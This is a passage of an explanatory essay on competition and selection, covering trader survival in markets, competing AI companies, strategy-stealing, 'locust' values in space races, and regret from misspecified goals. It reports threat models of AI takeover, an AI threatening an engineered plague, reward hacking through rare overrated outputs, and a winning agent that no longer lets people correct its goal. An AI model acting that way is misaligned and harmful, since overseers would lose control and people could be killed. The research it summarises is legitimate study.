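The price of a $1 ticket on heads is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by the wealth they invest. As wealth moves towards the more accurate traders, the price moves towards their beliefs. Blume and Easley point out that with logarithmic utility and equal patience, wealth shares change exactly as probabilities do under Bayes' rule, so the market behaves like a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are the traders' beliefs.

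This selection can make prices less accurate. Suppose one trader believes 55% and another believes 64%, with equal wealth and patience. The price starts at 59.5%, very close to the true probability. The second trader has the lower relative entropy, so it gradually gains almost all the wealth and the price rises to 64%. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes the general problem that selecting the most accurate trader loses the accuracy gained from balancing opposite biases.

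Traders with equal survival indices don't settle into equal shares either. If a coin is fair and two equally patient traders put the chance of heads at 45% and 55%, neither has an advantage. Each additional heads over tails multiplies the second trader's relative wealth by 0.55/0.45. After 10,000 tosses, a typical gap between heads and tails is 100, enough to make one trader about 500 million times as rich as the other. The lead keeps changing hands forever, but at any given time one of them is likely to hold almost all the wealth.

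A third trader might try to profit by copying whichever of these two is ahead. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, shows that this strategy leads to ruin even without transaction costs. The copier switches only after the new leader has pulled ahead, so it is still copying the old leader on the toss that changes the lead. In this example, each change of lead multiplies the copier's wealth relative to the leader's by 0.45/0.55, so a copier that started level has about 9% of the leader's wealth after 12 changes.

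Comparing the copier with one trader at a time would miss this, because the copier repeatedly gets far ahead of each of the other two. Whichever one is losing may be losing much faster than the copier. Massari's test instead compares a trader with the whole market. If all traders are equally patient, a trader vanishes if and only if its beliefs are less accurate than a Bayesian mixture of everyone's beliefs. Massari also shows that adding a trader can reverse which of two vanishing traders does better, so comparing the two directly might not predict their ranking in a larger market.

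Traders can also learn from experience. Blume and Easley found that among Bayesian learners who include the truth in their hypotheses, those with fewer parameters to estimate do better. For example, one trader might assume that coin tosses are independent and estimate a single probability, while another allows each toss to depend on the last and estimates two. If the tosses really are independent, both learn the truth, but after n tosses the second trader's relative wealth has fallen roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This is much slower than the exponential decline caused by a fixed error.

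### Missing markets and long waits

In a complete market, a trader with a guaranteed income can still end up with nothing, because it can sell its claims on all future income. People and companies usually can't do this, which is one reason real markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley give an example in which some traders are too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. The rational traders' best response is to spend more now and save less, but their wealth then shrinks until the optimists dominate.

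Missing markets also protect traders from their errors. Suppose the only available bet is on whether tomorrow will be sunny. A trader who is right about the chance of sun but badly wrong about whether rain or snow is more likely may bet exactly as an accurate trader would. Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, prove that for any surviving trader in an incomplete market, some incorrect beliefs would lead to the same outcome.

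They also construct economies in which a trader survives despite being both less patient and less accurate than its rival. This trader's errors affect prices, and it might not survive if it adopted correct beliefs. But incomplete markets don't favour bad forecasters in general. Sandroni found that traders with logarithmic utility and accurate beliefs still have an advantage in these markets.

Even in complete markets, selection between nearly equal traders can take too long to matter. Suppose the traders who put the chance of heads at 60% (the true value) and 58% start with equal wealth and are equally patient. The accurate trader is ahead whenever heads has come up more than about 59% of the time. The less accurate trader has about a 37% chance of being ahead after 250 tosses, roughly a year of trading days at one toss per day, and about a 14% chance after 2,800 tosses.

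Luck can hide the effect of patience for even longer. In the example with discount factors of 0.959 and 0.960, the accurate trader still has about a 29% chance of being ahead after 10,600 rounds. A discount factor of 0.96 is fairly ordinary for a round of one year, in which case this would be 10,600 years. When Yan calibrated his model, he found selection "excessively slow". He also found that slight differences in preferences could let an investor with persistently and substantially wrong beliefs dominate the market.

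### Competing for users

An AI company can use data from its users to improve its service, so a company that loses users may learn more slowly and fall further behind. *Competing bandits* (Mansour, Slivkins and Wu, 2017) studies this feedback with two companies that run bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs.

Users arrive one at a time, and each chooses a company. The company's algorithm selects an option for the user, who receives a reward and reports it. Each company learns only from its own users. Users know both algorithms but not how earlier users fared.

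If every user picks the company with the higher expected reward, a company that explores loses its users. Suppose the two companies' algorithms behave identically for 49 steps, always choosing the option that currently looks best. On step 50, one of them would try a less promising option to learn more about it. From the 50th user on, everyone chooses the other company. The company that would have explored never benefits from what it would have learned, so both companies do best by never exploring on purpose.

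A slight preference among users can also decide the whole market. If users choose one of two companies 51% of the time when both look equally good, that company can get every user after the first few, whatever its rival does. This holds under a mild assumption about the options.

The outcome changes if some users choose at random. If each company always has at least a 10% chance of getting the next user, a company with a sufficiently better algorithm can keep learning while it is behind, and it eventually has a 90% chance of getting each new user. To be sufficiently better, its algorithm must fall short of the best possible reward by less than half as much as its rival's, even if it has learned from only 5% as many users. If the better algorithm's shortfall after n users were n^(−1/2) and its rival's were n^(−1/3), the theorem would apply only after 512,000 users. The theorem does not cover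 an algorithm that is always 1% better.

The better algorithm can also lose. A rival could copy it but give half its users the option that currently looks best, without exploring. It learns more slowly, but it offers the next user slightly more on average. The rival wins 90% of users from the moment the original algorithm starts to explore.

In the third version, the probability that a user chooses a company changes smoothly with the difference in expected reward. The better algorithm then needs a much smaller advantage in learning to end up ahead, but it typically attracts only slightly more than half of the users. As both algorithms approach the best possible reward, the difference in quality shrinks and the market approaches an even split.

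Competition therefore encourages better algorithms most when users respond to quality but not too sharply. The model leaves out reviews and other information about past users' experiences, which Mansour and colleagues identify as a major open question. Users might learn from reviews that an algorithm has improved after exploring early, but reviews could also make users leave sooner after a bad result.

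### Why model producers become alike

*Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) examines what kinds of AI model producers will build if users can choose a different model for each task. A user picks a model of quality v with probability proportional to e^(v/β), where β measures how noisy the choice is. If two models have qualities of 5.05 and 5.00, the better one gets 51% of users when β is 1, 62% when β is 0.1 and 99% when β is 0.01.

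Suppose a new producer enters a market with two tasks, and the existing model has quality 5 on both. The producer has 12 units of quality to divide between the tasks, and β is 1. If it puts 6 into each, it wins 73% of users on both tasks. If it puts all 12 into one task, it wins nearly all users on that task and almost none on the other, for an average of 50%. A producer that wants the highest average win rate therefore prefers the even split, which makes its model a slightly better version of the existing one.

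Users would prefer a specialist, because it raises the average quality they receive, added over the two tasks, from 10 to about 17, compared with about 11.5 for the even split. Weaker producers have different incentives. With only 8 units, specialising gives an average win rate of 48%, compared with 27% for an even split, because a model with a quality of 4 on both tasks would lose most users on each.

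Existing producers also have a reason to imitate each other. If a model has a share p of users on a task, a small improvement on that task raises its share in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at an even split but 0.09 when one model has 90% of users. With two producers, the figure is the same for both, so both prefer to improve on the task where users are split most evenly. If they improve at the same rate, neither gains users.

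A small improvement can even make users worse off. If one model has a quality of 5 and the other improves from 1 to 4, the average quality users receive falls from about 4.9 to 4.7, because more of them choose the worse model by mistake.

Donahue and Raghavan propose ranking models by win rate multiplied by quality, which would encourage specialisation. Using scores from MT-Bench-101, a benchmark with 13 tasks, they calculated the best design for a new model entering a market of three weak ones. To maximise its win rate, the new model should score at least 6 out of 10 on every task, but to maximise the proposed measure, it should score 10 on twelve tasks and 0 on the other, which would benefit users more overall. The calculation assumes that a producer can freely move quality from one task to another, but better training often improves performance on many tasks at once, so the choice between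 specialising and spreading effort may be less stark.

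## Values as a competitive advantage or handicap

Patience can outweigh accuracy in a market, but when people worry about what powerful AI systems will want, they usually have other values in mind, such as honesty, concern for human beings or a dislike of suffering. A simple argument suggests that values like these don't affect which agent ends up with the resources:

1. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more money, energy and computing power, so agents with different goals start by competing for the same things.
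2. A way of getting these resources works equally well for an agent that wants to use them for something else.
3. Agents with equal resources and equal ability can therefore expect equal shares in the end, whatever they want.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this argument in *Can goodness compete?*, a talk he gave in July 2025. He imagines a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The utilitarian can do everything its rival does until the end, when it makes happy beings instead of paperclips.

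The second step is the strategy-stealing assumption, named by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In his example, AI systems with goals of their own control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. If the humans form 99 groups, each as effective as the AI systems, every group should end up with as much influence as the AI systems do. Humans would then keep 99% of the influence over the long-run future. Christiano means flexible influence, which people can decide how to use later, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

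The assumption doesn't require people to do the work themselves. Carlsmith expects human workers to become wildly uncompetitive with AI at almost every job, but he separates labour from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a security guard for their children, for example, use the guard's labour to serve their own values. People could direct AI systems in the same way if they can build systems that reliably pursue the goals they are given. Christiano considers failure to build such systems the most important way the assumption could be wrong. If every highly capable AI wanted paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who also wanted paperclips.

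Carlsmith then supposes that engineers have solved this problem, so that any remaining handicap comes from the content of the values.

### A majority that can use its rival's strategy

The argument about 99 groups goes back to Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In these games, each player chooses an action and receives a non-negative share of a total of 1. The games are also symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they swap shares.

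Suppose one player out of 100 has a clever policy and the other 99 form a coalition. Each member of the coalition can adopt the same policy, choosing its actions independently. All 100 players are then in the same position, so each can expect 1% of the total and the coalition can expect 99%. This works even if nobody in the coalition understands why the policy is good.

The guarantee is weaker when the rival is larger. Against 30 players, a coalition of 70 can form two groups of 30, with 10 players left over. Each group can expect as much as the rival, so the rival gets at most a third on average and the coalition at least two thirds, slightly less than its 70% share of the players. A coalition of 60 facing 40 can form only one group of the rival's size, so its guarantee falls to one half. According to a comment under the post, no stronger guarantee is possible in general.

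A minority has no such protection. Suppose 100 players each pick a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who picked the most popular number split everything equally. If 51 of them secretly agree on a random number, each of the other 49 has one chance in 1,000 of matching it, so the 51 can expect more than 99.9% of the total. Even in a symmetric game, then, shares of the outcome may not match shares of the starting resources.

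Taylor considers the problem that a small group may find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse. Her proof still holds in this case, because the groups within the majority don't have to share secrets with each other. She is less satisfied with the assumption that players can copy an action regardless of where they are. If one agent gets rich by drilling a nearby oil field, its policy is useless to an agent with no oil nearby. To copy it, the second agent would need a general method for turning its own circumstances into resources, and Taylor leaves open how to extract such a method from a rival's behaviour.

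The theorem also can't show that values make no difference. It assumes the game treats all players alike and every player is willing to take every action. If some players' values rule out an action or lower its payoff, the game is no longer symmetric.

The term "strategy stealing" comes from a game theory proof in which neither player watches or imitates the other. Suppose the second player in the board game Hex had a strategy that always won. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if they were the second player, since an extra stone never hurts in Hex. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof doesn't show how the first player should play.

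The strategy-stealing assumption is that an agent whose values differ from its rival's has an equally good strategy available. The agent may need to plan as well as its rival to find that strategy. Even when such a strategy exists, imitation can fail because the imitator always acts after its rival. For example, a company can't copy a rival's purchase of the only suitable site for a data centre, and an agent disabled by a rival's first strike can't copy that strike.

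### Strategies that some values rule out

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and Carlsmith gives a shorter, overlapping list. Several of these failures concern strategies that an agent could use but would hate to use. A paperclip maximiser may be willing to lie, cheat and steal, while an agent with moral constraints refuses. The most effective strategy might also involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, and an agent that wants power to prevent these things would lose part of what it was fighting for if it used that strategy.

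Good values could also help, since honesty may attract trading partners and free societies may be more productive than tyrannies. Carlsmith is wary of relying on this because liberal societies have done well for about a hundred years, a short record for judging every possible political arrangement.

Agents that care about people also have something fragile to protect. An AI that only wants paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, and an AI that serves humans would gain little by making the same threat in return, because the paperclip AI doesn't care whether people die. The paperclip AI could be vulnerable too, since its machines depend on power stations and chip factories. People's minds can also be attacked. If an AI does whatever its owner wants, a rival can redirect it by changing what the owner wants. Owners could protect themselves by cutting off contact with everyone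 else, but few would accept that.

Persuasion can favour some values even when nobody is under attack. Christiano suggests that it may be easier to win people over to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to a subtle set of values. If so, the side with the simple ideology would win more converts with the same campaign budget. This advantage could matter well before anyone builds very powerful AI.

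Acting on other values takes time or money. An agent that stops to work out what is right may fall behind one that never does, even if the second agent would regret its choices on reflection. An agent that wants its successors to share its values has to check them, while one that is indifferent to value drift (gradual change in what its successors want) can skip the checks. People also want to spend some of their resources on living well now. If the AI systems in Christiano's example put all their resources into influencing the future and humans put in only a tenth of theirs, the AI systems' share would rise from 1% to about 9%. He regards this as a one-time advantage and notes that a majority could recover some of it by taxing savers.

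Threats can be far more damaging. Christiano imagines a group with 1% of the resources threatening to destroy the world unless it receives half. A majority that wants the world to survive can't credibly make the same threat. Taylor's theorem doesn't cover this case, because the shares in her games always add up to 1, so no action can destroy part of the total.

The failures don't all favour bad values. A member of Carlsmith's audience pointed out that an agent with bad values might have scruples or vulnerabilities too. Carlsmith agreed, and admitted that it is "a little cheat-sy" to choose the rival from the space of all possible value systems. It would be surprising if no conceivable values had an advantage over good ones, but that doesn't show that anyone will build an agent with those values. Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to reason with,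 as long as people keep track of the ways it could fail.

### Wasteful races and locusts

Some competition leaves every competitor worse off. The economist Robin Hanson developed an extreme example in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) to predict how aliens would colonise space. Colonists land at a star or another "oasis", grow, and launch seeds that travel to other oases. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty star system, so the first seed to arrive takes it.

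In Hanson's model, if colonists differ in their preferences and the wave travels far enough, its leading edge will consist of those whose behaviour keeps them there. They launch enormous numbers of seeds from each oasis, and on average only one survives to settle another. They also put great effort into making seeds hardier. A million seeds that can penetrate twice as far are worth as much as a trillion plain ones. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

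Carlsmith gives this kind of race as an example of a problem that coordination could solve. If all the colonists want to do something with the stars they reach, they would all prefer to slow down and waste less. The same is true of two countries that would both rather have smaller arsenals. In both cases, the rivals need a way to make credible commitments, which may be difficult. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers from MIT and Columbia, analyzes such a race between AI companies and suggests that rivals could coordinate a slowdown, mainly through trust and transparency.

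Coordination doesn't help against what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" values. A locust in his sense wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and has no further use for them. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser would regret the lost paperclips and might agree to stop. The locust has no reason to agree, because the burning is what it wants. (Carlsmith came to regret the name, which makes such agents sound like pests, and suggested "power maximiser" instead.)

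In a simple model, two agents each hold 100 units and compete for 144 unclaimed ones. Each can spend any number of its own units, and the unclaimed units are divided in proportion to spending. Spent units are lost. An ordinary agent tries to end up with as many units as possible, while a locust spends everything it has.

| Behaviour | First agent ends with | Second agent ends with |
|---|---|---|
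| Both agree to spend almost nothing | 172 | 172 |
| Both are ordinary and have no agreement | 136 | 136 |
| First is ordinary, second is a locust | 104 | 120 |
| Second is a locust and first copies it | 72 | 72 |

Without an agreement, two ordinary agents spend 36 units each, and both would gain 36 by making an agreement. Against a locust, an ordinary agent does best by spending 20. The locust then has 54% of what remains, and the race has destroyed 120 of the original 344 units. The ordinary agent can keep an equal share of influence by copying the locust, but this is a bad strategy by its own values because it leaves the agent with 72 units instead of 104.

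An agent that only wanted to own as much as possible would accept the 172 units, so the problem is with agents that value the wasteful behaviour itself. Carlsmith says that making concessions to these agents is like cooperating with a player that always defects.

The two problems can merge over time. In Hanson's model, selection at the frontier favours colonists who care mainly about staying there. Even if all the agents who start a race would prefer to slow down, their descendants might not, and an agreement to slow down that was possible at the start may no longer be possible.

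### How large a handicap has to be

A handicap in an agent's growth rate keeps lowering its share for as long as growth continues, while a one-time handicap lowers it only once. The eventual loss from slower growth therefore depends on how much growth there is to compete over.

The largest expansion anyone has seriously studied is across the reachable universe, which Anders Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, estimates to contain about 10²² stars. Suppose two groups start in one solar system and expand until they hold that many stars, and one group's growth rate is always 1% lower than the other's. When the faster group has multiplied by 10²², the slower group has multiplied by (10²²)^0.99, which is smaller by a factor of about 1.7. The table shows the slower group's final share for several growth-rate handicaps, assuming that neither group interferes with the other.

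| Growth rate lower by | Final share if it starts with 50% | Final share if it starts with 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49% | 99% |
| 1% | 38% | 98% |
| 5% | 7% | 89% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 38% |

A group that starts with 99% of the resources could therefore tolerate scruples that slow its growth by 1%, even over an expansion to the whole reachable universe, but not a 10% handicap. Some values would probably slow growth by much less than 1%. The utilitarian in Carlsmith's example can postpone making happy beings until the expansion is over, and carrying instructions to make them later should hardly slow down a spaceship. But refusing to use the most productive form of labour because it involves suffering could easily slow growth by more than 10%.

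The calculation stops when every star has an owner. If groups can keep taking stars from each other after that, even a small handicap eventually becomes decisive. Suppose a group holds 99% of the stars and its rival has a growth advantage of 1% per year. The first group still has about 97% after a century but only 0.4% after a thousand years.

The first-come rule can also make a very short delay important. On a journey of a billion light years at close to the speed of light, a group that spent 1,000 years reflecting before launch would lose only as much time as if its ships were slower by one part in a million. But a rival that skipped the delay and had equally fast ships would arrive first everywhere if nothing else varied. Random differences in the journeys could outweigh such a small lag, and the group that waited might use the time to build better ships.

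Sandberg shows that gathering resources first can beat leaving early. In one example, a group uses 80% of a solar system's resources to reach a destination 200 light years away in 240 years. A second group has fewer resources and would need 361 years if it left at once, but it can arrive in 214 years by first settling nearby stars and using their resources for a faster launch. The first group could have done the same, so Sandberg calls its early launch a major strategic mistake. A locust that uses all its resources for immediate speed might make the same mistake, though an intelligent one would presumably realize this and gather resources first too.

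He also finds that extra speed soon becomes expensive. If a group turns a fraction f of its mass into probes and the rest into the energy to launch them, their speed is

v = c √(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. With half the mass in probes, they travel at 87% of the speed of light. To reach 99.5%, the group has to cut the probes' share to 10%, which means launching a fifth as many. Dust and radiation also set limits on speed. Sandberg concludes that powering the expansion should use only a very small share of the resources it can reach, which makes him less pessimistic than Hanson. He allows for exceptions, such as a group that has reached the speed limit and launches huge numbers of probes in the hope that one gets through first.

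### Whether owners can defend what they hold

If defence is much easier than attack, competition largely ends once every star is owned, and slower growth no longer puts a civilisation further behind. Sandberg assumes that a civilisation facing invasion could destroy its resources rather than surrender them, so the invader would have used resources on the attack and gained nothing. But he notes that this deters only invaders that want the resources, and a locust might be happy to have them destroyed.

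Distance may protect the defender better than threats do. 80,000 Hours' *War in space* considers a laser fired at the Milky Way from the Andromeda galaxy. The attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably enough to hit, but a habitat or fleet that keeps changing course could by then be anywhere in a huge volume of space.

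A commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimates that there is about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, and that leaving locusts unrestrained would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. The second figure follows from the first if locusts take almost nothing when defence is easier and almost everything when it isn't. Neither number comes from a model of combat. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare, and says he is no expert on the physics.

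The comments also raise the possibility of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state. It would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path, and no local defence could stop it. If an agent with few resources could trigger it, defenders who owned 99.9% of the stars would still not be safe unless they policed every place where someone might try.

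Carlsmith also doubts that agents have a single level of competitiveness. A shark would beat a gorilla in water but lose to it on land. Among three agents, the first can beat the second, the second the third, and the third the first, like the three plans in Colonel Blotto. Locusts might excel at reaching empty galaxies but do badly at holding them against patient neighbours. An agent's values could therefore handicap it at one stage of a competition and help it at the next.

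### Restraint and its dangers

A majority that can stop anyone from creating a dangerous type of agent doesn't have to outcompete it. Christiano thinks a large coalition of humans could prevent a minority from doing something bad without matching its strategy. If locusts are the only serious problem, banning them might be enough, and agents with all other values could compete freely.

Carlsmith takes this remedy seriously but finds it frightening. Besides forbidding locust-like agents, the authorities might have to limit space colonisation, reproduction, technological progress or military power. He compares them to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children to keep them from overthrowing him. Whoever enforces the limits needs enough power to overrule everyone else, and could misuse it. The result might be a totalitarian state, or a stagnant world in which established groups shut out newcomers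 as guilds and monopolies do.

The control might also fail at its purpose, because selection works inside institutions and within populations of AI systems as well as between civilisations. Agents that pursue power as a means may gradually come to want it for its own sake, and those that do may spread. To prevent this, the authorities would have to notice small changes in values without stopping people from learning and changing their minds for good reasons. A civilisation that restrained itself successfully could still lose to aliens that hadn't, though Carlsmith guesses that life is so rare that no aliens are within reach.

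How much restraint is worth its risks also depends on how bad a world of unrestrained competition would be. Locusts that build spaceships and fight clever rivals would probably have to be highly intelligent. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, such a future would contain a great deal of consciousness. Cooperation might survive where it is useful, and constant adaptation might produce something as varied as an ecosystem. Carlsmith is more doubtful about pleasure and beauty, expects little kindness towards the weak, and thinks it quite plausible that the result would be terrible.

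One questioner argued that markets reward agents for giving people what they want, so competition could favour good values. Carlsmith replied that markets serve whoever has the money. An AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants staples could both gain from trade in an economy that contains nothing anyone else would value. He concluded that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least where locust-like values are concerned, despite the dangers of such restraint.

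The timing of any restraint matters too. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. These personalities range from those who would strip their surroundings as fast as possible to those who would disturb them as little as they can. Sandberg points out that groups separated by great distances can't enforce an agreement, so they need good rules before they lose contact. He estimates that using up resources too early, instead of saving them for the far future, could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰. But rules made that early would come from people who have had little time to work out which values they want to protect.

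## How much is lost when the winner's values are slightly off

Suppose one agent has won and controls all the resources, so its values determine what it does with them. A judge with almost the same values evaluates the result. The judge's regret is how much worse the winner's chosen outcome is, by the judge's utility function, than the best one available. Depending on how the two sets of values differ, the regret can be close to zero or close to the full value of the best outcome.

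### A bound on the loss

Let U be the judge's utility function and V the winner's, and suppose they differ by at most ε on every outcome. Let u be the best outcome according to U, and v the outcome the winner chooses because it is best according to V. Then

U(v) ≥ V(v) − ε ≥ V(u) − ε ≥ U(u) − 2ε

The first and last steps hold because the two functions never differ by more than ε. The middle step holds because the winner likes v at least as much as u. So the regret is at most 2ε. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and the functions never differ by more than 0.01, the judge loses at most 0.02.

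No smaller bound works in general. Suppose U gives outcome A 0.52 and outcome B 0.50, while V gives both 0.51. The winner is indifferent between them, and if it chooses B, the judge loses the full 0.02.

The same argument works when chance affects the outcome, because two averages can't differ by more than the largest gap between the paired values being averaged. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a version for policies, in which the largest gap between two reward functions limits how much any policy's score can differ between them, and therefore limits the regret.

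The difficulty is that "every outcome" includes outcomes that nobody has thought of and only a very powerful agent could bring about. Two agents could agree about everything that has ever happened and still disagree completely about one of these outcomes.

### Two ways to split a budget

Suppose the winner has a budget of 1 to split between two goods, x and y. The judge's utility is x + 0.99y and the winner's is 0.99x + y. The judge gets 0.99 instead of 1, a loss of only 1%, even though the judge would spend everything on x and the winner spends everything on y.

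Now suppose the judge's utility is x^0.99 · y^0.01. The judge would spend 99% of the budget on x and 1% on y, for a utility of about 0.95. The winner cares only about x and spends nothing on y, so the judge's utility is zero.

In the second case, the two utility functions differ by less than 0.05 on ordinary budgets, where y gets between 1% and 50% of the money. But they differ by 1 when y gets nothing, which is the budget the winner picks. The bound still holds, but with an ε of 1 it guarantees nothing.

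The table shows the judge's utility for different amounts of spending on y.

| Share of the budget spent on y | Judge's utility |
|---|---|
| 1% (the judge's choice) | 0.946 |
| 0.1% | 0.932 |
| One millionth | 0.871 |
| One billionth | 0.813 |
| Nothing | 0 |

A winner that gives y a tenth of its proper weight would spend 0.1% on it, and the judge would lose only 1.4%. A badly wrong weight does little harm here as long as it isn't zero.

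### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies omissions of this kind in a more general model. A robot changes a world with several attributes. A person wants more of all of them, but the robot's goal includes only some, and limited resources force trade-offs. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there, because otherwise the robot could score higher by shifting resources from that attribute to one its goal includes.

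The paper's example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. None of the four amounts can go below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100, so the best total is 20, with 5 of each. The system's goal counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose it starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly towards its goal, the total rises to 20, then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 each and diversity and well-being at zero. Someone who checked on the system early would have seen the total rising.

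In this example the loss is limited because the omitted amounts can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be as large as you like under two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Suppose x + y can be at most 1, y can be negative, and the judge's utility is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ. An even split gives the judge the highest possible utility, about −1.2. A winner that wants only x lowers y as far as it can to make room for more x. The judge's utility is then about −148 if y can fall to −5, and about −22,000 if y can fall to −10.

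The first condition usually means diminishing returns, where the last unit of x is worth much less than the first. It fails if the judge's utility is linear, such as x + 0.99y. A winner that ignores y then does no harm, because the judge also gains from every unit moved from y to x.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two remedies. The robot can leave the omitted attributes as they are, so that any gain measured by its own goal is also a gain for the person. Or the person can keep changing the goal as circumstances change. In the example, a designer who stopped the system when all four amounts reached 5 would keep the total of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under some further assumptions about diminishing returns, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome. But the person has to stay in charge of the goal, and an agent that has already won has no need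 to allow that.

### Distances that track regret

A useful measure of the distance between two sets of values would be small exactly when the regret is small. Skalse and colleagues prove that their standardised distances do this for reward functions. If the winner prefers one policy to another, the judge's loss from the change satisfies

loss ≤ C × (judge's best score − judge's worst score) × distance

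where C is a constant for the environment. They also prove a matching lower bound: for some pair of policies, the loss is at least a smaller constant times the same product. Any other measure with both properties can differ from theirs only by limited factors.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains one of these distances, which runs from 0 to 1. At 0, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and at 1 they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, which means they are roughly unrelated.

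With the linear budget, if the winner has to spend all the money, the judge's utility is always between 0.99 and 1, and the two agents rank every split in the opposite order. Their distance on this scale is 1, the maximum, and the judge loses 100% of what was at stake in the decision. If the winner could also leave the money unspent, the judge's utility would range from 0 to 1. The two agents would agree that wasting the money is by far the worst option, so their distance would be close to zero. Neither agent's values change between the two cases. Whether their values count as "slightly different", or the loss as 1%, therefore depends on which alternatives are included.

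Skalse and colleagues tested their distance measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, each with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.856, compared with 0.778 and 0.782 for two earlier measures. This is good evidence that the method works when someone can write down both reward functions, but it can't yet measure how far an AI's values are from human values, because nobody can write down human values for the whole future.

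A small error can also become serious when an agent values something, such as money, that is only a means to its real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case of this. Suppose, for illustration, that reaching the real goal gives a reward of 100 but takes about 1,000 steps each time, for an average of 0.1 per step. The agent's reward function also wrongly gives 5 per step for staying at a halfway point. The agent gets 50 times as much reward per step by staying there, so it never reaches the real goal again, even though the error is only 5% of the largest reward.

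### Rare but very large errors

The winner's utility function may be accurate for most outcomes and very wrong for a few. Whether this matters depends on how the errors are distributed, because a powerful agent searches so many outcomes that it will find the extreme ones.

Suppose the winner can choose among a million outcomes, and the judge's utilities for them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best outcome has a utility of about 4.86 on average. If the winner's errors also follow a bell curve, and its utilities have a correlation of 0.995 with the judge's, it chooses an outcome worth about 4.84 to the judge.

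Now suppose the winner is exactly right about almost every outcome but overrates one in 10,000 by 10 units. The correlation between the two sets of values is still 0.995. But about 100 of the million outcomes are overrated, and the winner chooses the best of those. It is worth only about 2.5, so half the value is lost.

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that optimising a measure can become useless or actively harmful if its errors have heavy enough tails. Errors have a heavy tail if very large ones are rare but still much more common than under a bell curve. With such errors, searching more outcomes keeps turning up larger mistakes.

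They also estimate how selective it is safe to be. If a measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the true goal and its errors have heavy tails, choosing anything more exclusive than the top 14% may be counterproductive. Choosing safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Under a bell curve, their limit for a correlation of 0.99 is about one outcome in 50 billion. In practice, a correlation measured on ordinary outcomes gives very little indication of which limit applies.

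Developers often train a language model to earn a learned reward but penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this precaution can fail. If the reward's errors have heavy tails, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty and still be no more useful than before. It does this by behaving normally nearly all the time and very occasionally producing an output whose reward is far too high. For example, an output that wrongly gets a reward of a million adds 100 to the average reward if the model produces it once in 10,000 tries.

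If the errors have light tails and don't depend on the true utility, relaxing the penalty leads to unlimited gains in true utility. Kwa and colleagues tested two small open reward models and found that their rewards were mostly consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring, but they think that errors in practice probably depend on the true utility and that future rewards could have heavier tails.

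Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that errors are independent of true utility. When both follow bell curves and true utility varies more than the error, true utility keeps rising as the agent optimises. In their heavy-tailed case, large errors tend to occur where true utility is low, so true utility falls towards its minimum, and it falls faster when the tail is lighter. Raising the target tenfold cuts expected utility to about a hundredth in one version and to a ten-thousandth in another with a lighter tail. We therefore can't predict the loss from how heavy the tail is without also knowing where the errors occur.

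### How much information a safe goal needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell an AI about human preferences to make its goal safe. They compare a robot that acts at random, which falls over and does little harm, with a superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal, which may rearrange the world into something that scores highly on that goal but is useless to everyone else. They count an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set somewhere between the values of these two results.

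Their main theorem gives a minimum number of bits:

bits needed ≥ D / p

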